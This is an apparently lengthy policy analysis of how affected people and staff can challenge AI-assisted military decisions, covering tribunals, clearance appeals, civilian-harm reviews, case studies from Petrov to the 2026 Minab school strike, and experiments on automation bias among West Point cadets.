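Software could prevent this hearing from taking place. A tribunal is required only if there is doubt about the captive's status. Suppose a program that analyses phone contacts gives a 97% probability that the cook belongs to the militia. The officer who captured him may then feel no doubt and never convene the three officers who would have heard about the restaurant. Additional Protocol I guards against this by presuming that a captured fighter is a prisoner of war if he claims to be one. That helps a real fighter more than it helps the cook, who says he isn't a fighter. The better rule would be that a captive's plausible denial creates doubt, whatever the program's score.

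If a tribunal presumed that a model's score was accurate, the cook would have to disprove a calculation he had never seen. The Combatant Status Review Tribunals, which the United States ran at Guantanamo from 2004, presumed that the government's evidence was genuine and accurate. An officer assisted each detainee but did not act as his lawyer. In *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008), the Supreme Court found that detainees had limited means of rebutting the government's case and might not even know the most critical allegations, and it let them challenge their detention in ordinary federal courts.

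### Clearances and careers

People inside the armed forces have better documented ways to appeal decisions about themselves. Under Executive Order 12968 of 1995, an agency that denies or revokes an American's security clearance must explain its decision in writing, in as much detail as national security permits. If asked, it must also supply the documents behind the decision, as far as public-access and privacy laws allow. The person may hire a lawyer, reply in writing, appear in person and appeal to a panel of at least three members, two of them from outside the security field. Employees of defence contractors have a separate procedure with a hearing before an administrative judge.

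This procedure covers automated assessments only indirectly. Software now checks clearance holders' criminal and financial records continuously and alerts staff to anything that may matter. Clearance holders can appeal the eventual denial or revocation, but not the alert. If the software confuses a sergeant with a debtor of the same name, the written explanation should mention the debt, and she can correct the mistake with a letter from her bank. But if a model ranks her as an unusual risk and an investigator then finds a minor problem, the explanation may mention only that problem. She could answer it fully without learning that the model's ranking prompted the investigation.

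An agency head can also withhold a step of the procedure by certifying that allowing it would damage national security. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a board hearing federal employees' appeals could not review the substance of a clearance decision. The executive branch therefore usually makes the final decision.

Each US service has a board for the correction of military records, which can fix an "error or injustice" in promotions and other career matters. That phrase is broad enough to cover a faulty ranking by software. But the applicant has to identify the error, normally within three years of discovering it, and a soldier who knows only that she wasn't promoted would struggle to do so. Telling candidates that a model ranked them, and which entries in their records it used, would harm the services far less than the equivalent disclosure about a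 target, because the entries concern the candidate's own career.

### People in the target area

Armies don't notify either the people they are about to attack or bystanders, though they sometimes warn civilians to leave an area. These warnings don't give anyone a chance to argue that the target is wrong, so any review comes after the strike, through an investigation, a claim or a payment.

After a US strike in north-western Syria on 3 May 2023, the military claimed to have killed a senior al-Qaeda leader, while social media reports identified the dead man as a civilian, Lutfi Hasan Masto. *U.S. military concludes airstrike in Syria last May killed a civilian* (CBS News, 2024) reports that the military took almost a year to agree. CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, wrote in its summary that investigators had interviewed more than forty witnesses and found that US forces had misidentified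 their target but had complied with the law of armed conflict. Nothing public suggests that AI was involved. Even this unusually thorough review, which confirmed that the people who disputed the strike were right, recommended no action against anyone, and many of its other findings remain classified.

Most reviews are much shorter. A US-led coalition strike in Mosul on 21 January 2017 killed at least 15 civilians. Airwars, a British organisation that tracks civilian harm, describes the resulting assessment as brief and without any recommendation for a fuller investigation. The assessment includes a survivor's account from an interview with the *Los Angeles Times*. Airwars counts at least 8,198 civilian deaths from the coalition's war against Islamic State, while the coalition has admitted 1,437 casualties. The gap shows how many families believe they have a case that the coalition hasn't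 accepted, though it doesn't measure either side's errors because the two use different evidence.

Compensation is just as uncertain. The US Foreign Claims Act excludes damage from combat. Congress has separately allowed the Pentagon to make voluntary *ex gratia* payments, which don't admit liability, to people harmed by its operations. Courts offer little help. In 1998 the United States destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan, claiming that it was linked to al-Qaeda and chemical weapons. The owners had lawyers and had identified the factual error they wanted to prove. They sued, but in 2010 a federal appeals court refused to decide whether the US claim was true, because it considered the decision to strike a political question.

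### The American civilian-harm programme

In August 2022 the Pentagon published an action plan to reduce civilian harm and respond to it better, with 11 objectives and 133 actions to complete by September 2025. The plan called for common procedures for assessing reports of harm, a shared database, an expert centre and dedicated staff in the commands. Federal law separately requires the Pentagon to have a policy on civilian casualties that includes a public way to submit allegations. An affected family can use this process but has no right to a particular answer.

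The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General (2026) evaluated the plan in a report of 13 May. By February 2025, the Pentagon had issued a department-wide policy, opened the centre and made much progress on the rest. The report lists seven objectives as mostly complete and four as partly complete in its main text, but six and five in its appendix. Also in February 2025, two senior officials proposed cutting the programme back. The Secretary of War had announced no decision by April 2026, but the work largely stopped anyway. Staff left or moved to other jobs, the steering committee stopped meeting, and the army ended funding for the database. The Pentagon fully met none of the objectives on time.

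The inspector general concluded that the department may not be complying with its own policy, which federal law requires it to have. Just Security, a legal publication, interprets the report as revealing actual violations. The Under Secretary for Policy disputed the inspector general's conclusion. He said the department had complied with the law by appointing a responsible official and keeping the centre staffed, and he saw no need for a compliance plan. The inspector general answered that the law also requires the official to oversee the policy and ensure that it covers matters such as investigating allegations and responding to harm. Both of the report's recommendations remained unresolved.

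Cutting the database matters most for appeals. Without one, each command keeps its own files, and a reviewer can't easily see that the same kind of error has occurred in three places. The programme's own record on the database was poor, though. The main text of the inspector general's report describes it as on track for October 2025, but users who tested it found it unusable, according to the appendix. On the day the report came out, the commander overseeing the war in Iran said the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools (The Intercept, 2026). The former head of harm assessments at the Pentagon's centre called the report a "whitewash" for playing down the damage. In July, ten Democratic senators and representatives wrote that the cuts had left the Pentagon unable to meet its legal duties (a later article in The Intercept, 2026).

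Two smaller findings are relevant to software. The Joint Staff had not set common levels of confidence that intelligence must reach before a commander can treat a target as positively identified. It denies that the plan required this. Either way, a reviewer who learns that a model was 85% confident has no shared standard for judging whether that was enough. The Joint Staff also had not given assessment teams a minimum list of questions to answer about each incident, which would have been the obvious place to ask whether AI had helped select the target.

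### A strike with no record of AI use

On the night of 2 February 2024, the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. That month, CENTCOM's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, told Bloomberg that the military had used computer vision to find threats, and linked this to the strikes. One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. The coalition, CJTF-OIR, reviewed the incident because Airwars had reported it, according to the coalition's report. The Pentagon acknowledged one civilian casualty from that night's strikes. For all of 2024, the Department of Defense reported to Congress that its operations had killed two civilians and injured two.

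A year after the strike, the family received a letter of condolence that didn't explain what had happened. Al-Rawi's brother says they received no payment. In Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a CENTCOM spokesperson first says there is "no indication" that AI was used in the targeting process, then says the military has "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore described. Both statements can be true, but then the first doesn't show that AI wasn't used. If nobody recorded the use of AI, an investigation would find no indication of it even if a model had picked out the car.

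The evidence doesn't show that AI caused al-Rawi's death, or even that it helped select this target. He was a bystander, so the model might have classified the car correctly while a person misjudged who was near it. The family could show that he was a civilian without knowing anything about the software, and the United States has accepted that he was.

People affected by a strike can't dispute the reason for it. They may know who owned the car and why it was there. But they don't know whether a model marked it, what it was supposed to be or which facts would have mattered, so they can't tell how much of what they know is evidence. An independent reviewer with every clearance would be no better off, because there is no record. No one can search for other cases in which the same model made the same mistake. In Stewart's study, claimants without access to evidence nearly always lost, even though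 they knew which system to complain about.

Airwars has read hundreds of US civilian-harm assessments and found none that examined the technology used in choosing the target. The US agency that runs part of Maven has since adopted a standard label for intelligence products made with AI. The label would help if logs kept it attached through nomination, approval and strike.

### How the AI laws exclude defence

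The European Union's AI Act gives people affected by AI some of what al-Rawi's family lacks, but not when armed forces use the AI. Article 86 lets a person ask for an explanation of the part that certain high-risk systems played in a decision that significantly affects them. Article 2(3) excludes systems marketed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the user is an army or a private contractor.

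The word "exclusively" limits this exclusion. A targeting system is clearly excluded, but if an army lends a surveillance system to the police for ordinary crime, the Act applies to that use. It is less clear whether the Act applies when a defence ministry uses a commercial program for ranking job applicants to rank officers, because whether promotion is a military purpose is open to dispute.

Article 14 of the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI requires states to ensure that affected people get enough information to contest decisions made with certain AI systems, and have a way to complain. But Article 3 excludes "matters relating to national defence", such as targeting, from the convention. States may choose whether to apply the convention to national security, on the understanding that they still respect international law, including human rights law. A government could therefore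 apply it voluntarily to security clearances.

These exclusions leave older law in place. In *Hanan v. Germany* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights considered a 2009 air strike near Kunduz, Afghanistan, in which a German colonel's order led to the deaths of the applicant's two sons. The court accepted that Germany had a duty to investigate the deaths effectively and found that it had done so. This duty could require investigators to find out what a model contributed to a decision, but it doesn't give the family a right to have the targeting decision reversed.

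### Secrecy, advocates and review bodies

Armed forces have good reasons to keep some of this information secret. If CENTCOM explained which features of a parked car make a model flag it, armed groups would park differently. An internee who learned which neighbour had informed on him might have the neighbour killed. But these reasons apply only to particular facts about a case. Moore had already told the press that AI helped find that night's targets, so telling one family whether it had done so in their case would have given an enemy almost no useful information.

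Where secrecy is justified, a state can let someone trustworthy see the evidence on the affected person's behalf. Britain has used security-cleared lawyers called special advocates since the late 1990s, at first in deportation cases that rested on secret intelligence. The advocate reads the closed material, argues for disclosing more of it, and challenges the rest at hearings the affected person can't attend. Once the advocate has read the material, they generally can't discuss the case with that person without permission. In 2009 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled in a case about control orders that the person must be told enough about the allegations to give the advocate effective instructions. In 2011, many special advocates still told the government that closed hearings were inherently unfair.

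The ban on communication would hinder some challenges to AI evidence more than others. Without any information from the client, an advocate with technical help could show that equally good models disagree about him, or that the army never tested the software on people like him. But if the score depends on a visit to a village, only the client knows that his sister lives there, and the advocate can't ask him about it. The advocate can prepare for this by asking about every relative and journey before opening the file. A better rule would let a judge approve specific questions to the client after the advocate has read it. Advocates are also expensive, and no state could supply one for each of 150,000 detainees.

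Independent review bodies are better suited to large numbers of cases. An inspector general can read secret files from many cases and find an error that no single family could see. However, the affected person takes no part and may never hear the result, and the body usually can't issue binding orders. It also depends heavily on officials' cooperation, as the civilian-harm evaluation shows. Officials refused to let the inspector general's staff observe a steering committee meeting or use the tool that tracked the plan's progress, and the department then rejected the main recommendation. Just Security adds that the Pentagon's previous inspector general had been suddenly dismissed, and that the successor's earlier ties to the administration had raised doubts about the office's independence.

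Advocates are the better remedy for internment, where a person is in custody, there is a hearing and the decision can still be changed. For strikes, a review body with a legal right to the records would probably achieve more, because its findings could be used to correct a model before the next target is nominated. The review could not undo any deaths, and families would still need a separate explanation and payment.

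## What happened when machine outputs were wrong or wrongly rejected?

An investigation after a strike can't undo it, so someone has to catch a wrong output before anyone acts on it. The five cases below include false outputs that people believed, a false one that an officer doubted, and a correct one that a crew overlooked. They became public through disasters, interviews and leaks, so they don't show how often staff catch errors on an ordinary day. But they give some detail about who had evidence against the output, how much time those people had, and whether they could reach anyone able to stop the action.

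### Petrov, 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a bunker near Moscow that received data from Soviet early-warning satellites. His screen showed the launch of an American missile, then four more, and the computer gave the alarm its highest reliability rating. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, writes that Petrov chose not to alert his superiors. Petrov gave a slightly different account to the BBC in 2013, saying that he telephoned the duty officer at army headquarters and reported a malfunction. If so, he raised a challenge with someone who could act on it.

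He had some grounds for doubt, since he expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, not five, and didn't fully trust the new satellite system. Radar operators also told him they saw nothing, although missiles launched minutes earlier could still have been below the radar horizon. According to the interview, the protocol treated those operators as a support service and required him to decide from the computer readings.

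Petrov's doubt was also statistically reasonable. Suppose a warning system raises a false alarm on one night in 1,000, and a real attack comes on one night in a million. Even if the system detects every real attack, about 99.9% of its alarms will be false. Nobody knows the true rates, and Petrov didn't do this calculation, but a high reliability rating means little unless the engineers have accounted for how rare attacks are.

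An American missile would have needed about half an hour to arrive. No rule limited how long Petrov could think, but if the attack was real, every minute he used left his leaders with less time. He waited 23 minutes before he felt sure that nothing had happened. Investigators later concluded that the satellites' sensors had picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

Petrov's superiors then reprimanded him for leaving gaps in his log, which is unlikely to have encouraged others to question the computer. Much of this story comes from Petrov's own recollections decades later. No one knows what the Soviet leadership would have done if he had confirmed the alarm, so the popular claim that he saved the world is hard to assess.

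### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, a radar and weapons-control system that tracks aircraft automatically. The system's recordings show the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian identification code, but operators in the control room called out that an F-14 fighter was descending towards the ship.

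This case has the best evidence of the five, because a navy investigation under Rear Admiral William Fogarty could compare the recordings with what the crew remembered. The crew seem never to have looked properly at the correct machine reading, although people often describe them as having rejected it. The large screens in the control room didn't show altitude. An operator had to read it from a small display and compare successive numbers to tell whether the aircraft was climbing or descending.

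The crew also had reasons to expect a fighter. They were in a gun battle with Iranian boats, and they had heard that F-14s were operating from Bandar Abbas, the airport the airliner had just left. One operator reported a military identification code, which probably came from another aircraft on the ground there. Once someone had said "F-14", people tended to hear whatever fitted that identification, which the investigation called "scenario fulfillment".

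About seven minutes passed between the aircraft's take-off and the missile launch. During that time, one officer told the captain that the aircraft was possibly commercial, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him. The altitude, read aloud twice, would have been much harder to ignore than a bare remark, which is easy to acknowledge and then forget.

The frigate USS Sides was tracking the same aircraft. Its captain, David Carlson, later wrote that he hadn't considered it a threat. He didn't intervene, and by his account he assumed the better-equipped cruiser had information he didn't. The airliner's pilots could have corrected the misidentification, but most of the radio warnings went out on a military frequency they couldn't receive, and the others didn't identify the airliner clearly enough for the pilots to know they were the ones in danger.

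Always believing the machine would have saved Flight 655 but made Petrov confirm a false attack, while always following human judgement would have prevented only the false confirmation. Petrov compared the alarm with evidence from outside the satellite system, but nobody on the Vincennes compared the claims that a fighter was diving with the altitude the ship's own system was recording.

### Lavender in Gaza

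Unlike Aegis and the Soviet satellites, the Lavender software reportedly uses machine learning. In April 2024 the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* and its partner Local Call, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that the Israeli army had used Lavender early in the Gaza war to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinian men as suspected militants. According to Keating's summary of the report, personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender's outputs, despite evidence that it was wrong up to 10% of the time.

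The officers described checks of about 20 seconds, mostly to confirm that the person was male. This would catch women marked by mistake, since Hamas's armed wing has few if any women, but not a policeman whose phone records look like a fighter's or a man who shares a fighter's nickname. If 10% of 37,000 people were wrongly marked, that is 3,700 people, and almost all of the men among them would probably have passed the check.

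On this account, the officers could have disputed a name, but they had no duty to look at the intelligence behind it and little time to do so. A longer check would have been laborious but possible. At half an hour per name, checking 37,000 names would take 18,500 hours, or about 23 eight-hour days for a team of 100 analysts. Nobody told the men they were on the list, so they couldn't dispute it.

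The army denied the central claims. In a statement to the *Guardian*, it said that it doesn't use AI to identify terrorists or predict who is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that analysts must examine each target independently. The army's description has since become somewhat more accepted. Kahn and colleagues, for instance, mention database searches as one use of the Israeli systems. If Lavender is the system that does these searches, the first reports were wrong to present it as a machine that chose whom to kill.

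That correction wouldn't show how carefully people checked the names, since an officer can spend 20 seconds on a name whether it came from a database search or a model's recommendation. The 10% figure reportedly came from the army's own check of a few hundred cases, but the army has not published that check, and there is no public, independent confirmation of either number.

### The school at Minab, 2026

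On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in the south of the country. The reported death tolls differ somewhat:

- In March, Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) gave at least 168, citing UN and Iranian officials.
- The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) gives more than 150, including at least 123 children.
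- A UN fact-finding mission reported 157, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).
- Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman who introduced articles of impeachment against Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in November, gave at least 156. Mehr News Agency's *اعتراف آمریکاییها به قتلعام کودکان میناب*, an Iranian report on his speech, lists 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents who had come to get their children out, a driver, a pharmacy technician and a teacher's unborn child.

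The record that led to the strike was about a decade old. The school stood on land that had belonged to a naval compound of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, cited by Military Times, found that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016. An image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. Reuters found that the school also had a website and was active on social media. American targeting data still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The hypothetical warehouse case involves the same error, though the tenancy record there was only 14 months old.

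Most public information about the American side comes from unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal investigation and spoke to Bloomberg. Newspapers in several countries have retold this account, so their reports are not independent evidence for it. The satellite images and the website are much firmer evidence because anyone can look at them.

According to these officials, at least one intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 and logged remarks about them, but in a system that wasn't connected to the main database that informs targeting. The analyst had grounds to challenge the record and nearly seven years to do so, but lacked a channel to someone who could change it. It isn't clear whether the analyst knew that the remarks would go no further.

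In late February, the administration wanted an overwhelming first strike, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours. In past conflicts, staff had needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets and check them against an operation's objectives. According to the officials' account in the Los Angeles Times, Maven condensed much of this work into several minutes.

A brief search for each site might have been enough at Minab and would have taken a reasonable amount of work. Ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets is about 167 hours, or a little over eight hours for each member of a team of 20. Planners had identified some of these sites years earlier, so they could have done much of the checking before the order came.

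The Pentagon's civilian-harm staff could also have raised objections. Their reviews weren't mandatory but had become routine. None of them looked at the Minab site, because Hegseth's cuts had reduced Central Command's team from ten people to one and commanders had decided not to involve the group in planning. The Los Angeles Times notes that it's unclear whether a review would have identified a problem. A reviewer who mapped the area's civilian buildings would have had a good chance of finding the school, which had its own website, but one who read only the target folder might have found nothing wrong.

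Nobody could easily have stopped the strike after that. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company and has no inside knowledge of the case, told Military Times that it was almost certainly a strike on given coordinates. A crew that launches a cruise missile at coordinates doesn't see whether there is a playground at the target.

### The role of AI at Minab

Within weeks of the strike, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether AI, including Maven, had identified the school as a target, and whether a person had verified it. The Pentagon hasn't answered publicly. Officials told Bloomberg that someone had entered the site into Maven with its old classification, along with other potential targets, and that it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. They haven't explained how much of the recommendation came from a model's ranking and how much from the people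 using the software.

The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* reasonably concludes that the reporting doesn't show an AI system independently deciding to attack a school. Former military officials told the news site Semafor that humans were to blame because they had supplied old data. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, but his belief is about how such strikes normally work, and it would also be true if a commander had approved the whole list of targets without opening any of their folders.

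Military Times reports that the language model inside Maven ranked targets by importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike. No public evidence shows what, if anything, it wrote about Minab. If it drafted a justification using the site's classification from the same database, that would have looked like a separate reason for the strike but added no information about the building. Military Times also puts Maven's accuracy at identifying objects at roughly 60%, but that figure seems to have little to do with this case because the known fault was an old database entry, not a misread image.

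The officials' most specific claim about AI was that some Central Command personnel had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. They couldn't say why the personnel expected this. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for spotting deficiencies in it, and that there's no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data, but added that users often work from assumptions that differ from the contract.

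If the officials are right, staff took the absence of a warning as a sign that someone or something had checked. Both accounts can then be true: Maven did what Palantir had agreed it would do, and its users relied on a check that didn't exist. An analyst who believes the software looks for old records has less reason to look for them herself.

### Maven after the strike

Palantir has since added such a check. According to a person familiar with the matter, quoted in the Los Angeles Times, Maven now re-reviews the intelligence behind a target for anything that would disqualify it and flags inconsistencies that people may have missed. The same person said it had already caught some anomalies. Nobody has published how many it caught, how many it missed or how often it raised a false alarm.

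This is a sensible change, and software that can compare a record's date with recent satellite images may well find the next error like the one at Minab. But it can only find contradictions within the data it can access. The 2019 remarks were in a separate system, so re-reviewing the main database would have turned up the same wrong classification. The change also makes the old assumption partly true, which may lead staff to rely on that assumption more. The reported changes don't include a new way for analysts who know something about a site to say so.

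### Findings about Minab so far

The UN mission has published the only official findings. In September it found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed war crimes in the Minab strike and in a strike at Lamerd the same day that killed 22 people. It concluded that the US had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, which Article 57 also requires, and that this failure went beyond negligence. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the mission's report isn't binding.

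The Pentagon began its investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Officials say the report has been all but complete for months. In mid-October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Hegseth's advisers intended to hold the report until after the elections at the earliest. A provision in the House defence bill would require the Pentagon to send the final report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. The Pentagon maintains that the investigation is ongoing, and the United States has not publicly accepted responsibility.

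This delay matters because, if the 2019 remarks never reached the targeting database, other remarks in that system may not have either, and each could concern a building still on a list.

### The Chinese ship, 2026

During the same war, a false report nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing people familiar with it. All later coverage depends on their article, and neither the Pentagon nor the command involved replied to their questions.

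US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, supplied information about the ship's cargo manifest. As Ynetnews retells it, an analyst at Special Operations Command entered this into a chatbot, which combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

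The second use of AI caused much of the harm. Readers might have asked what a chatbot's answer was based on, but they had good reason to assume that an analyst had weighed the sources for a standard report, as is normally done. The formatting added no evidence and removed the most useful warning they could have had. American officials told CNN that no single set of rules governs how staff must verify AI-generated information before using it in operations, so the analyst may not have broken any rule by not mentioning the chatbot.

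Commanders then prepared to intercept the ship, according to four people cited in Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. Two of them said that armed personnel were getting ready to board. Aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report and found that the analyst had used AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. One source said the report was "entirely false" and had almost started a war, though boarding a ship needn't lead to one.

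A late human check stopped the operation, but as Keating points out, CNN didn't report exactly how the error came to light. Someone may have asked for the manifest, a specialist may have recognised the material, or a senior officer may have wanted to read the source before boarding a Chinese vessel. These possibilities would suggest very different remedies. CNN also couldn't establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

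The analyst was in the best position to catch the error because they had the manifest and no aircraft was waiting. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former air force intelligence officer now at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from, but AI makes it easier to feel confident while seeing less of the source. Several veteran officials told CNN that AI also increases the pressure to publish quickly. Experiments on how far people rely on machine advice can test such explanations better than one leaked incident.

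### Where a challenge was possible

| Case | First good chance to object | Last good chance | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrov | Petrov, on seeing the alarm | Army headquarters, after his call | Petrov objected at the first chance |
| Vincennes | Any operator who read the altitude | The captain, before firing | One officer voiced a doubt, and the ship fired |
| Lavender | The analyst who checked a name | The officer who approved the strike | Disputed: reportedly a 20-second check |
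| Minab | The analyst who saw the changes in 2019 | Whoever approved the first day's targets | The analyst's remarks never reached the targeting database |
| Chinese ship | The analyst with the manifest | Officials, with aircraft in the air | Officials objected at the last chance |

Lack of time only partly explains these outcomes. It mattered a great deal on the Vincennes, where the crew had minutes and were under fire. Petrov also had minutes, but he judged the alarm correctly, helped by having only one alarm to consider and a telephone to headquarters. At Minab, the easiest time to correct the record was years before anyone was in a hurry. An objection in 2019 would have taken an analyst and a database manager perhaps an hour, and no commander would have had to delay anything.

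The distance between the evidence and the decision seems to have mattered more. On the Vincennes, the correct altitude was available in the same room as the captain. At Minab, the 2019 remarks and the target list were in separate systems, and the people who approved the strike had no reason to know the remarks existed. Telling staff to be more sceptical might have helped on the ship, but a sceptical commander at Central Command would still have needed someone to connect the databases or look at a recent picture.

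The two cases from 2026 also differ in how unusual the proposed action was. Boarding a Chinese ship over nuclear parts was exceptional, which may be why someone went back to the source. The school was one of more than 1,000 entries and had an ordinary military label. If officials look hardest at the decisions that seem most dramatic, they are most likely to miss a wrong entry in a long list of routine targets.

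## Do people challenge machine advice when they can?

Experiments can show how often people accept a wrong output, because the experimenter knows the right answer and decides when the machine is wrong. Single cases like the Chinese ship can't show this. In the experiments below, people often accepted bad advice when unsure of their own answer. Military cadets did so less often than other young people, for reasons that are still unclear.

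### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. A person can act on a wrong output, which is an error of commission, or fail to act because the system gave no alert, which is an error of omission. Officials said after the Minab strike that staff had assumed Maven would flag old records. If so, staff made an error of omission when they left the school on the list. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is the better guide. It leads analysts to dispute sound nominations, which takes up reviewers' time, whereas automation bias leads them to let false ones through.

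A single mistake doesn't prove either bias. Suppose a system is right 95% of the time, an analyst is right 70% of the time, and she has nothing else to go on. She should accept the system's answer, even though this will sometimes lead to a mistake. She is biased only if she relies on the system more or less than its accuracy warrants.

### The West Point experiment

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested both biases on cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course, offered them a tiny amount of course credit, and got 236 complete responses. The cadets learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their wing taper, wing-tip shape and tail shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had to identify ten more aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In the harder rounds, one of the three features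 was completely hidden.

After each first answer, the cadet usually received advice and could change the answer or keep it. The adviser was an algorithm or a human analyst, and either had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing. The researchers varied all this at random, including whether the advice was right. No advice arrived in about one round in nine, and the first answer stood.

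The comparison group came from an identical experiment on 9,000 adults in nine countries, which Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe in full. Kahn and her colleagues picked out the 702 people who had been to university and were 25 or younger. They had three hypotheses:

1. Cadets would show more automation bias than the public, because officers are under pressure to decide quickly and may not understand AI's limits.
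2. Cadets would show less automation bias, because of their training.
3. Cadets would show less algorithm aversion, because their training gets them used to decision support.

Overall, cadets changed 6.5% of their answers after advice, and the public changed 11.6%. The rates by type of adviser were as follows:

| Adviser | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |
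| Extensively tested and trained | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Still in testing and training | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The paper's summary statistics give rates about twice as high, 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. In both sets of figures, cadets changed their answers roughly 40% less often than the public. Cadets also took into account how well tested the adviser was, which made no significant difference to the public. Neither group treated algorithmic and human advisers very differently.

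Changing an answer can be the right choice, so the main test took into account whether the advice was correct. It used only the easier rounds, where people could see enough to work out the answer, and only those with an algorithm as adviser. The public switched to wrong advice in 9.0% of 1,592 decisions and the cadets in 3.9% of 516. In a second analysis, which counted only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, the rates were 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets. These results supported the second hypothesis but not the first. The third was not supported either, since both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of decisions.

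### Doubts about the West Point figures

The 45% probably overstates algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues say they limited this test to rounds in which the algorithm contradicted the person's first answer. But 938 people with five easier rounds each, four-ninths of them with an algorithm, would make about 2,084 decisions in total, and the test includes 2,108. Rounds with contradictions should make up only about half of that total. If the test also includes rounds in which the algorithm agreed, a cadet who correctly answered "friendly", got the same answer from the algorithm and kept her answer would count as averse to algorithms.

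This problem affects the finding about wrong advice much less, because that finding counts only people who changed a right answer to a wrong one. Cadets scored 77% in the practice rounds, so they probably had more right answers that wrong advice could change, which makes their low rate more impressive.

However, the public scored only 52% in practice, where guessing would have scored 50%. Someone who is guessing loses little by taking advice, so the public's errors may reflect ignorance of aircraft as much as excessive trust in machines. The gap remained after adjusting for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

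It is also hard to know what made the cadets different. People aren't assigned to West Point at random, so the difference may come less from the academy's training than from the kind of person it admits. The public answered in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and the cadets in 2025. Kahn and her colleagues suggest that education in AI helped, and the cadets did know more about AI. But in the researchers' analysis, a person's knowledge and experience of AI didn't predict whether they followed wrong advice, which counts somewhat against that explanation.

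The claim that cadets have "better calibrated trust" also needs qualifying. The advice was right about half the time however the adviser was described, so cadets gained nothing by relying more on the "extensively tested" one. Relying more on systems described as well tested is still sensible in a force that labels its systems honestly.

The participants were volunteers who had not yet commanded anyone. They were not under fire, and wrong answers had no consequences for them. The experiment could detect errors of commission but not of omission. A cadet who disagreed with the algorithm kept her own answer and did not have to tell a major that his target was wrong. Her choice was therefore more like an override than a challenge, and the experiment does not show how many cadets would speak up in a headquarters.

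### A little knowledge of AI

The full sample of 9,000 adults suggests that learning about AI can at first make people rely on it more. Horowitz and Kahn scored each person on a single index of AI knowledge, familiarity and experience. People at the bottom of the index had a 20% chance of changing their answer when an algorithm advised them. The chance rose to 25% in the middle and fell to 16% at the top. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand.

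The top of that curve is based on few people. Three-quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31 on an index that ran to almost 0.9, and only 25 people got both knowledge questions completely right. Switching less often also isn't automatically better, since half the advice was correct. The results for people who did badly in practice are a stronger sign that knowledge helps. Among them, those with little AI background were right only about half the time when they followed an algorithm's correction, compared with nearly 70% of the time for those with the most.

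People with above-average trust in AI were considerably more likely to follow an algorithm described as well tested than one described as still in testing. Among those with less trust, the description mattered less than their general opinion of AI. A force that publishes good test results may therefore do little to persuade sceptics of AI.

### Random advice about whom to kill

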